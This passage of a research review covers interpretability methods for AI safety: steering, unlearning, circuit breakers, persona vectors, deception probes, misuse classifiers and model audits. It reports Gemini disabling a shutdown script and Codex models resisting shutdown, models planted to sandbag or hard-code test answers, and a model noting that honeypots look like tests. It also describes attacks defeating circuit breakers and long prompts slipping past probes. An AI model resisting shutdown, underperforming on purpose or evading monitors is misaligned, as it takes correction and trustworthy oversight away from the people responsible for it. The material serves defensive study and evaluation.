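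The choice of baseline matters just as much. Orgad and colleagues object to "grading on a curve", or comparing interpretability methods only with one another. Someone who steers a model to refuse harmful requests should also try a well-written prompt and a little fine-tuning, and check that unrelated abilities have not suffered.

Results at any level can also fail later, when other people try to replicate or break them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in 56 models and had an AI agent look for them. On models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing, tools that use activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the tougher training, the same tools lowered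 it by more than three percentage points, so testing only the easier models would have made the tools look worth recommending.

### Proxy tasks

Nobody can yet test whether a method will keep a much more capable future system safe, so researchers need a measurable substitute that they can attempt on today's models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the December 2025 post in which Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind announced their team's change of direction, recommends first stating the real goal, called a North Star, and then choosing such a substitute, called a proxy task. Researchers then try the simplest methods on the proxy task before inventing new ones. A proxy task is good if success would make them more confident of progress towards the real goal. For someone who hopes to catch a model scheming against its developers, finding a goal that colleagues have hidden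 in a model could qualify. Reducing an SAE's reconstruction error did not qualify, because the team could not say how much error was acceptable or what a reduction would make possible.

The advice to start simple comes partly from the team's own experience. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems on a computer and sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. Methods that use activations took a lot of resources to apply to such a large model, so the team read the reasoning Gemini wrote before acting. The behaviour seemed to come from confusion over two conflicting instructions. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied. However, the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

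Proxies can mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". If a model admits in its reasoning to 95 of the 100 lies in a benchmark, the detector scores 95 per cent. If a deployed model lies strategically and admits to only 5 lies in 100, the detector catches 5 per cent. The benchmark mostly measured how often the model admitted to lying. Both traditions face this problem. If researchers find an honesty direction by telling a model to pretend, the direction may partly reflect the pretending. A circuit that explains one-sentence prompts may not be the one that matters in a long conversation.

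*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* makes a related objection, using deception probes as its example. Tools that work without a deep understanding of the model only postpone the need for that understanding until someone has to validate them. To validate the lie detector, for example, its developers would need either confirmed examples of strategic deception, which are scarce, or some knowledge of what the detector responds to.

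Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that a test is hard to interpret unless researchers specify the possible states of the world, the available actions, the information the decision-maker receives and the scoring rule. Suppose an auditor must flag models trained on toxic data, 90 per cent of the models are clean, and the score is accuracy. An auditor who never flags anything scores 90 per cent. If an ideal reasoner with the same information could reach only 92 per cent, no tool could add more than two points, and a disappointing result would reveal little about the tool.

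### Control and understanding

Control is the ability to change what a model does, while understanding is the ability to explain why the model does it and predict what it will do in new conditions. A steering vector can provide control to someone who doesn't know why the vector works.

A probe's success shows only a correlation. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to show that a successful intervention has limits too. If changing the activations at some layer changes how often a model refuses, it doesn't follow that those activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks. Claiming that a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak worked requires even stronger evidence, and the claim does not automatically extend to other prompts.

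Both approaches show these limits. Joshi and colleagues cite accurate probes whose directions did not reliably steer the model, and circuits that stopped accounting for a behaviour when the inputs changed. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found that the distance between the model's representations of positive and negative examples explained only 0.2 per cent of the variation in how well steering worked.

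A blind audit can measure understanding more directly. One team trains a model to have a hidden property, and a second team investigates without knowing what it is and commits to an answer. Because the investigators do not know the answer, they cannot read it into ambiguous evidence. In one such audit, three of four teams found the hidden objective. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, also penalised false alarms. Their investigators received five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. The others did not, but could have odd habits that made them look suspicious. To win outright, the investigators had to assign a probability of deliberate underperformance of at least 90 per cent to every model that did it and at most 50 per cent to every model that did not, with evidence that a referee could follow. Taylor and colleagues do not treat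 success after the answers are known as strong evidence that a method would have worked blind.

The scoring was more lenient in AuditBench, where the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. An agent that could only chat with the target model succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which had a second model write varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent without access to activations. When the target was steered towards honesty, the agent succeeded in only 22.3 per cent of runs, because steered models often reported misalignment they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

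SAEs helped little overall. On one model with a planted habit of hard-coding the answers to programming tests, they revealed features for the format of programming problems, but the investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed to identify the habit. Sheshadri and colleagues call this failure to benefit from the right clue a tool-to-agent gap. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the same clues, so an audit tests a tool and its user together. Success in an audit also depends on finding out *what* a model does, which may not require knowing how the model does it.

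### Does measuring progress drive out understanding?

In the May 2026 essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger Yogesh objects to the proxy-task standard itself. Interpretability research can be judged by whether it learns something real about a model or by whether it improves a metric, and Yogesh expects the second test to take over. Work on model internals has overhead that black-box methods avoid. If it has to beat those methods to continue, the research that survives will be whatever improved the metric, whether or not anyone learned anything. The essay's example is NLAs, which Yogesh thinks could fail both tests because the model that writes the descriptions is itself a black box and may describe things that are not in the activation.

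The example is weaker than the general argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat NLA descriptions as hypotheses and check them in other ways, as when they inspected the training data in the Russian case. They find that some descriptions are false. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for instance, an NLA may name a king whom the text never mentions. They also used NLAs to detect when Claude suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Detections rose when they steered Claude towards that suspicion, and fell or stayed level when they made the prompts more realistic. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, so they took 4 per cent as an approximate noise floor. These tests of understanding could have failed. Google DeepMind likewise accepts a prediction derived from a hypothesis as a proxy task.

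Yogesh's worry about selection remains. Orgad and colleagues, who want practical value to be a standard criterion, agree that exploratory work is essential and say early circuit studies laid groundwork for others. The objection also matters here because a metric that rewards changes in behaviour favours RepE over circuit analysis, which aims to explain. Circuit analysts should get credit for explanations that pass a demanding test, but a correct explanation becomes a safety result only when someone can use it to make a model safer.

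### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to emotion. They wanted to show that standard analyses made many comparisons without correcting for false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from AI, in which probes, SAEs and circuit-finding methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

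One experiment in the paper used probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT. Probes on every layer clearly beat guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, probably because even a random network passes on some information about which words a review contains. The proposed remedy is to compare the score on the real network, T, with the scores on B random ones:

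p = (1 + number of random networks scoring T or more) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks reaches T, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 20 do, p is 21/101, or about 0.21, and the result is unremarkable. Some controls, such as shuffling the labels, take even less work.

Circuits have a different weakness, which the paper illustrates with a tiny model. The model copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B, so we can't distinguish them by faithfulness or minimality. A more targeted intervention shows that both are incomplete. If a researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B still outputs 0. Setting B to 1 instead shows the same failure in the circuit with only A.

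Steering experiments also need controls. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction shifted the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the strengths tested. The intended direction moved the behaviour 18 to 34 points relative to the random one, so its effect was real, but a comparison with no steering would have misstated its size. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports more checks on a vector that makes a model use analogies. Random vectors of the same size had no effect, subtracting the vector weakened the analogies, and a test on creative writing showed that the vector did not merely simplify the text.

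The right control depends on the claim. A random network is a good comparison for the claim that a model has learned to compute something. A low-compute classifier that reads the text is more relevant to the claim that a probe is a useful monitor, because a monitor can be useful regardless of why it works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts usefulness as a goal but warns that benchmarks of usefulness can also produce false positives when researchers leave out controls and uncertainty estimates.

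### Tests for both traditions

A fair comparison puts the same questions to every result, whether it comes from RepE or circuit analysis:

1. Is it a demonstration, a tested gain, part of a real safety decision or in routine use?
2. Did it beat prompting, fine-tuning and other simple methods on new data?
3. Did the researchers rule out chance and trivial explanations with a suitable control, such as a random direction or a randomised network?
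4. How many false alarms or side effects came with it?
5. Does it provide control, understanding or both, and did anyone test the understanding blind or with a prediction made in advance?
6. Have other researchers replicated it or tried to break it, and what happened?

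## Changing model behaviour through representations

Detailed experiments support three of the four results that Hendrycks and Hiscott credit to RepE in the AI Frontiers essay: honesty, unlearning and resistance to attacks. The fourth, editing a model's values, appears to rest on a paper that changed a model by ordinary fine-tuning. Anthropic added another prominent method, persona vectors, in 2025.

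### Honesty

In the hardest version of TruthfulQA, a model has to pick the one true answer from several. The standard scoring method takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. The LLaMA-2 chat models of 2023 scored poorly this way, and the largest scored lowest, at 29.9 per cent. Zou and colleagues instead used LAT to extract a truthfulness direction from the models' activations, scored each answer along it and took the highest. Average accuracy across three model sizes rose from 32 per cent to between 57 and 61 per cent, depending on which examples they used to extract the direction.

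They concluded that the models often knew the true answer but gave a different one, and called this dishonesty. Another possible explanation is that a model can rank a popular misconception highly because it is likely to appear in text, without having any tendency to mislead.

They then steered the models towards honesty and went back to the standard scoring method. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

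| Method | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Variant of an earlier steering method (ActAdd) | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Fixed LAT vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Contrast vectors | 47.9 | 54.0 |

The widely quoted gain of 18.1 points is the difference between the first and last rows for the 13B model. Contrast vectors need more than three times the usual computation for each answer. Adding one fixed vector, which takes less computation, gained 6.5 points on the larger model and 3.1 on the smaller.

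Telling the models to be truthful did not help. When Zou and colleagues instead asked the 13B model to rate how truthful each answer was, its ratings picked the right one 50.3 per cent of the time. This beats LoRRA and comes within four points of contrast vectors, without access to activations. On the 7B model, the same prompt scored only 32.2 per cent. Rating answers can't make a model's own writing more honest, so it is not a full substitute for steering. But this form of TruthfulQA only tests the choice between answers, and on the 13B model a prompt could achieve most of the well-known gain.

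The evidence on free text consists of examples. When a prompt told a model to lie, adding the honesty vector made it correctly name the world's highest mountain, and subtracting the vector made an honest model lie. The same direction also served as a lie detector, but it responded even when the model was only discussing the consequences of lying.

Zou and colleagues also used LoRRA to reduce power-seeking and immoral behaviour in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that measures both. Over 30 games, the scores fell by only 4 to 7 per cent, and the models earned about as much reward as before or slightly more. Using LoRRA to increase these behaviours in the 13B model had little effect.

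One of their experiments shows that a direction can classify accurately and still have little effect when used to steer the model. They compared several ways of finding a direction that represents how desirable a situation is. The direction from logistic regression, a trained linear probe, classified situations most accurately, but strengthening or suppressing it changed the model's output little or not at all. Difference-in-means did best overall across the tests.

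These results are now three years old and come from models far weaker than current ones. They showed that steering can raise a benchmark score, but not that it is the best way to do so. On AxBench, a later benchmark by Wu and colleagues, prompting steered models better than the representation methods did.

### Unlearning

A model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions still has the knowledge to answer them, and a jailbreak may get it out. Unlearning is an attempt to remove that knowledge. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They then trained models to fail the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions while keeping their general knowledge.

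Their method works on activations at one layer. Let h be the original model's activation for a token, and h′ the activation of the copy in training. On hazardous text, training minimises

forget loss = ‖h′ − (h + cu)‖²

where u is a direction and c sets how far to push. On ordinary text, it minimises

retain loss = ‖h′ − h‖²

which keeps the copy's activations where they were. The total is the forget loss plus a multiple of the retain loss, and training changes the weights of only three layers.

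In the first version of the method, which Li and colleagues called CUT, u came from a contrast. They told the model that it was a novice in some hazardous subject, then that it was an expert, and subtracted the second activation from the first. This is RepE in the full sense, because the direction stands for a named concept. The later version, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), dispenses with the concept. As Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, describe it, the forget loss becomes

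‖h′ − cr‖

where r is a fixed random direction and c is large. Training no longer pushes the model towards ignorance of anything in particular. It scrambles the activations on hazardous text so that later layers can't use them. RMU therefore supports the idea of training on activations, but it is poor evidence that researchers need to find the directions of concepts.

Li and colleagues reported these accuracies for CUT and for SCRUB, the best of three earlier unlearning methods at reducing biosecurity knowledge. Guessing would score 25 per cent. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge.

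| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B with SCRUB | 45.2% | 38.4% | 53.7% |
| Zephyr-7B with CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B with CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

This was a clear gain over the alternatives of the time. MMLU scores fell only slightly overall, but the models lost much of their introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, which defenders need as much as attackers do. Li and colleagues suggested that companies could keep an unrestricted model for approved users.

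There is less support for the claim that the knowledge was gone. Li and colleagues' evidence was that linear probes on the unlearned models' activations did only slightly better than guessing, and that an automated attack failed to recover the answers to two questions. Two questions are very few, and a linear probe can miss knowledge stored in another form. A 2026 study of individual neurons found that unlearning mostly hides knowledge rather than removing it. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download. Li and colleagues had proposed unlearning mainly for closed models, whose providers control the weights and can repeat the procedure after a customer fine-tunes the model.

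RMU is still a starting point for research. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) builds on it but criticises it for disturbing activations without regard to which features they contain. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) objects that RMU's weight changes are uninterpretable and proposes an alternative that uses SAE features. Both criticisms concern a lack of the detail that bottom-up methods try to provide.

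### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues named circuit breakers after the electrical device that cuts the power when something goes wrong. They trained on activations, as in RMU, to make a model break down when it starts to produce harmful text. They did not identify any circuits in the models, so the name is misleading in a report on circuit analysis.

The reasoning behind it is attractive. Attackers can find endless ways of phrasing a request, but the harmful answers have much in common. If training disrupts the model's processing of the answer, it should not matter which trick produced it. On harmful text, the method minimises

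rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, h′)), with cos(h, h′) = h · h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

The cosine measures whether two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. Suppose the original activation is (3,4). At the start of training the copy's activation is also (3,4), so the cosine and the loss are both 1. If training moves it to (4,−3), at right angles to the original, the loss is zero. The loss can't go below zero, so moving the activation further towards the opposite direction wouldn't reduce it. On harmless text, a retain loss of ‖h′ − h‖ keeps the activations close to their original values. Its weight starts at zero and rises during training until it equals the weight of the rerouting loss. Zou and colleagues also tried RMU's random target, but training failed to converge.

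They tested the result with plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, none of which they had used in training. Circuit breakers cut Mistral-7B's average rate of compliance from 76.7 to 9.8 per cent, and Llama-3-8B's from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent. Scores for general ability fell by less than 1 per cent. The main comparison was with a Mistral model trained against one particular attack. It resisted that attack slightly better than the Mistral model with circuit breakers, but it complied 31.7 per cent of the time overall and lost about a fifth of its score for conversation.

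One drawback was that Llama-3 refused 6.2 per cent of ordinary requests from a set of real conversations, up from 2.2 per cent. Protection also depended on the training examples. A model trained on one category of harm resisted requests in similar categories better than in distant ones.

A simpler method worked almost as well as circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues trained a small nonlinear probe to recognise harmful activations and stopped the model whenever the probe detected them. At about the same rate of false refusals, Mistral complied with 14.3 per cent of harmful requests across five settings with the probe, 11.2 per cent with circuit breakers and 80.6 per cent with neither. The attacks were not designed to evade the probe, so these results may overstate its robustness. Even so, the probe provided most of the benefit on these tests without retraining the model.

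The strongest claims did not hold up for long. In June 2024, the paper reported that even an attacker who could directly alter the numbers that represent the input succeeded only 15.7 per cent of the time on Mistral and 9.6 per cent on Llama-3. In July, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) reported in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that a better-designed attack of this kind succeeded 100 per cent of the time on both models. They added that others were also finding the models vulnerable to handwritten jailbreaks.

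The attack requires access to the model's weights, and Zou and colleagues had already called it unrealistically strong. Schwinn and Geisler agree that it is unrealistic for closed models, and they broke three models without circuit breakers just as completely. They showed that the original test was too weak to support the conclusion drawn from it, but not that circuit breakers are useless against someone typing into a chat window.

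In October 2024, Zou defended the method with results from a public competition. Participants jailbroke nearly all of the 25 models within about an hour, but after a month they had still not jailbroken some versions of Cygnet, a Llama-3 model with circuit breakers. Zou conceded that an attacker with access to the weights could probably defeat the circuit breakers, and that fine-tuning probably would too. Public competitions are a tougher test than most benchmarks. But Cygnet combined circuit breakers with other techniques, so circuit breakers alone can't explain its success. Gray Swan AI, where Zou had developed Cygnet, also ran the competition. The evidence suggests that circuit breakers make a model considerably harder to jailbreak through its ordinary interface, but offer much less protection when its weights are public.

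### Value editing

Of Hendrycks's papers, *Utility Engineering* (2025), published three months before the essay, most closely matches the claim about editing values. In it, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that the choices of larger models fitted a consistent ranking. They then tried to replace one model's ranking with a more acceptable one.

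Mazeika and colleagues did this with supervised training on outputs, the standard method that RepE is supposed to improve on. They used a language model and profiles from US census data to simulate a citizens' assembly, and recorded how it voted on each pair. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give answers in the same proportions. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, and its political bias visibly decreased. The paper mentions RepE only as something future work might try.

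The MACHIAVELLI experiment used RepE on something close to values, but it appeared in the original 2023 paper. Hendrycks and Hiscott were describing work done since then, so if they had this experiment in mind, it doesn't belong on their list.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers automated finding these vectors. Their method starts from a written description of the trait. It prompts the model to show the trait in some responses and suppress it in others, averages the activations over each response, and takes the difference between the means of the two sets.

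The vectors attracted attention because of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the Anthropic team found that vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination predicted the personality changes that such fine-tuning causes. Adding the vectors induced the bad behaviour and subtracting them suppressed it. Being able to predict these changes is more useful than steering alone, because a developer could watch for a shift along the "evil" direction during training.

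Other groups have since confirmed the basic effect. In *PERSONA* (2026), adding more of a trait's vector steadily strengthened the trait, and subtracting the vector suppressed it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that ready-made vectors for various roles controlled sycophancy about as well as a vector built specifically for that purpose. This is convenient for users, but it also suggests that a vector's label only roughly describes what it affects.

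Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) ran the broadest test in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. They extracted vectors for 53 traits in two models with public weights, added them at increasing strengths and had a language model score the responses from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if the model already showed it strongly, steerable if the vector raised a low score by at least 10 points, and intractable if neither was true. They found 28 steerable traits in Qwen3-8B but only 18 in gpt-oss-20b.

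Most of the steerable traits were ones a developer would not want to increase, and hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy rose the most. Traits that an agent needs, including being ethical, already scored near the top of the scale, and steering raised them by fewer than four points on average. Zeng and colleagues conclude that persona vectors are more useful for probing what training has done to a model than for controlling it. However, they tested only adding vectors, and a safety engineer would more often want to subtract them.

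*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) tested steering by subtraction on models that narrow fine-tuning had made misaligned. Steering reduced the misalignment moderately, but a further round of fine-tuning on harmless data reduced it more. At some layers, excessive steering disrupted the output instead of improving it. Steering can still be the better choice when retraining is too slow or expensive.

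Steering can also be misused, because anyone who can steer a model away from a trait can usually steer it towards that trait as well. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that steering with vectors from narrowly fine-tuned models caused misaligned behaviour in unrelated categories, in some tests more severe than the fine-tuning had caused.

### How reliable steering is

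Most of the figures so far are averages, which can hide large differences between inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which a vector that worked on average did nothing for some inputs and had the opposite effect on others. Some behaviours could not be steered at all. Vectors also tended to fail when the prompt differed from the ones used to build them, and applying them at high strength made the text worse.

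Braun studied why steering is more reliable for some behaviours than others, using 36 sets of questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama-2-7B-Chat. A difference-in-means vector is the average of the differences between many pairs of positive and negative examples. If one pair differs by (3,1) and another by (−1,1), the average is (1,1). This points in roughly the same direction as the first difference, with a cosine of 0.89, but is at right angles to the second, so adding it would not move the model along the second difference. Braun found that steering was more reliable for behaviours whose individual differences agreed with the average, and for those whose positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector.

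This gives developers a quick check to run before they rely on a vector. It is unclear how far the check generalises, because *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that the distance between positive and negative examples predicted almost nothing. The two results may be compatible, since Braun's measure of separation also accounts for how widely the examples scatter. Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and largely on the same behaviours, so better prompts are unlikely to fix the problem. Braun's explanation is that many behaviours do not correspond to a single straight direction.

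*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steered Qwen 2.5-7B in strategic games and found a consistent asymmetry between adding a trait's vector and subtracting it. The two should have opposite effects if a trait is a position on a line, so the paper suggests that altruism and its opposite may not lie on one axis. Some asymmetry has a simpler explanation, since *PERSONA* found that a model already scoring near the maximum for dependability had little room to rise. *Persona Vectors in Games* also found that steering could affect a model's rhetoric and strategy differently, so a model may talk more generously without playing more generously.

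### One direction, four tasks

John Hewitt of Columbia University challenged the theory behind steering more directly in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (November 2026). He constructed counterexamples to the hypothesis's claims that a vector's length represents a concept's strength and that concepts combine by addition.

For the first, he used gradient descent to train a single direction v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v to the activations steered the model towards one task alone, such as writing with negative sentiment, and each of the other three strengths did the same for a different task. If the hypothesis were true, increasing the strength would have produced more of the first behaviour. For the second, he trained two vectors that each steered the model towards a different task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

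One objection is that these vectors are unnatural, because Hewitt searched for directions with strange properties and gradient descent is good at finding them. A difference-in-means vector summarises activations that the model really produces, so it might behave better. Hewitt sees no reason to call such vectors, or those from SAEs, more natural than his. An average of points in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and vectors trained by gradient descent steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define naturalness precisely and show that the definition excludes his examples, which he accepts may be possible.

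His reply is sound, but an existence proof doesn't show how common the problem is. Hewitt agrees that steering and linear probes often work well and that some directions may be truly linear. The steady increases in *PERSONA* are what the hypothesis predicts, at least over the range of strengths tested. Results with ordinary vectors give more support to the second counterexample. Zeng and colleagues added difference-in-means vectors for two traits at once, testing all 171 pairings of 19 general traits. In some pairs of steerable traits, both traits fell well below the levels they had reached alone, but this never happened in pairs that included a natural trait.

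Tests of a steering vector cover only the strengths and combinations that developers have tried. A vector that makes a model more honest at one strength may do something else at double that strength, or when combined with a vector for harmlessness. Hewitt recommends expecting the network to respond to any intervention in complicated ways, and relying on strong evaluations instead of the geometry.

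## Monitoring and auditing models through representations

A probe reads activations without changing them, so it avoids the side effects that make steering risky. It also adds little computation, because the model has already computed the activations. Largely for these reasons, probes have come closer to everyday use than steering has. But missed attacks create a false sense of security, and a monitor becomes too annoying to keep if it often flags harmless users.

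### Deception probes

The honesty direction that Zou and colleagues found in 2023 also worked as a rough lie detector. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, took up the idea in *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that probes can reliably detect hidden deceptive intent, often earlier and more efficiently than a classifier that reads text.

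The reliability of such a probe depends heavily on how many false alarms its users will accept, as *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents under pressure, shows. It replayed records of agents' work through a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used linear probes on that model's activations to detect falsification, concealment and equivocation. On records from a Gemini agent, the falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, which means that a randomly chosen positive example would score higher than a randomly chosen negative one about 98 per cent of the time.

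That nearly perfect result overstates how well the probe would work as a monitor, which needs a threshold. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the records that contained falsification. At 1 per cent, it caught 18.9 per cent. A combined detector for all three kinds of deception caught 35.9 per cent at the 2 per cent false-alarm rate.

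Even a 2 per cent false-alarm rate is high for an agent that works in many steps. If a job takes 20 turns and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. The probe also read GLM's activations rather than Gemini's, so it could detect signs of falsification in the record but had no access to anything Gemini computed and did not write down.

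### Probes in Gemini

Misuse is easier to monitor for than deception because experts can say which requests are attacks. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Security specialists chose and labelled short attack prompts. The harmless examples included ordinary chat and coding requests, and questions that only look suspicious, such as how hackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach. The researchers added synthetic conversations that become malicious over several turns. They mostly left out very long prompts because including them made training 22 times as expensive.

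The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores over the n tokens of the prompt:

score = (1/n) Σ w · hⱼ

Suppose harmful tokens score 10, harmless ones score −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero. A prompt of 100 tokens, 20 of them harmful, averages (200 − 80)/100 = 1.2, so the probe catches it. If an attacker puts the same 20 tokens in a prompt of 100,000, the average falls to almost −1 and the probe misses it.

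Using the highest score instead of the average fixes this but causes more false alarms, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. One linear probe that took the maximum of a running average missed only 1.7 per cent of long attacks but flagged 13.6 per cent of long harmless prompts and 75.4 per cent of harmless conversations about security.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. A small neural network transforms each activation, the probe takes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens, and the highest window sets the score. The table compares it with the simple average and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to look for attacks:

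| Test | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms, long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed long attacks | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
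| Missed known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed new jailbreaks by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe had an error close to Flash's at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The probe scored 2.64 per cent and Flash 2.04 per cent on a combined error score that penalised false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Running the probe first and using Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

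Google has since put misuse probes informed by this work into the public versions of Gemini, so probes are now in routine use. The figures in the table, however, come from test sets, not from the deployed system. Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. Since the selected probe starts with a nonlinear network, its success doesn't depend on harmful intent being represented as a single direction.

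### Anthropic's misuse classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version added 23 per cent to computing costs and refused 0.38 per cent of production traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) put a linear probe in front of these classifiers. The probe reads activations from every layer of the model it guards. They trained it on synthetic exchanges between users and an assistant, labelled by a classifier they had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4.

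Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge the answer while the model is still writing it. A harmful exchange often opens harmlessly, and ordinary training would teach the probe to be half suspicious of the opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position t by

wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(z)

where z is the averaged score. If three positions score −3, −3 and 3, the third receives 99.5 per cent of the weight. The harmless opening hardly counts, while in a harmless exchange one confident false alarm dominates the loss.

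The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges from red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They had not trained it on any exchanges from these people. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, about 1.4 per cent of attacks succeeded. A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 did only slightly better, and one about a third of its size did worse. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The researchers cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the results are weak evidence of how it would handle the very long prompts that defeated simple probes on Gemini.

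Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. In the full system, the probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. This combination works better than two text classifiers because the probe makes different mistakes from a text classifier.

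| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Red-teaming attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 |

The system clearly uses less compute, but it may not be more secure than the two text classifiers. They had five serious jailbreaks in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7, so finding only one could easily be luck.

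In December 2025 the researchers ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic in a shadow deployment, meaning it scored live traffic without affecting users. The probe forwarded 5.5 per cent of the traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05 per cent.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Monitoring looks for bad behaviour while a model is in use, and auditing looks for it before release. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers tested the model on 100 synthetic honeypots, which are scenarios that give an AI agent a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. Sonnet 4.5 took a misaligned action in none of them, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 did so in about 11 per cent. But Sonnet 4.5 wrote in more than 80 per cent of them that the scenario looked like a test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how the researchers investigated whether this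 evaluation awareness explained the good result.

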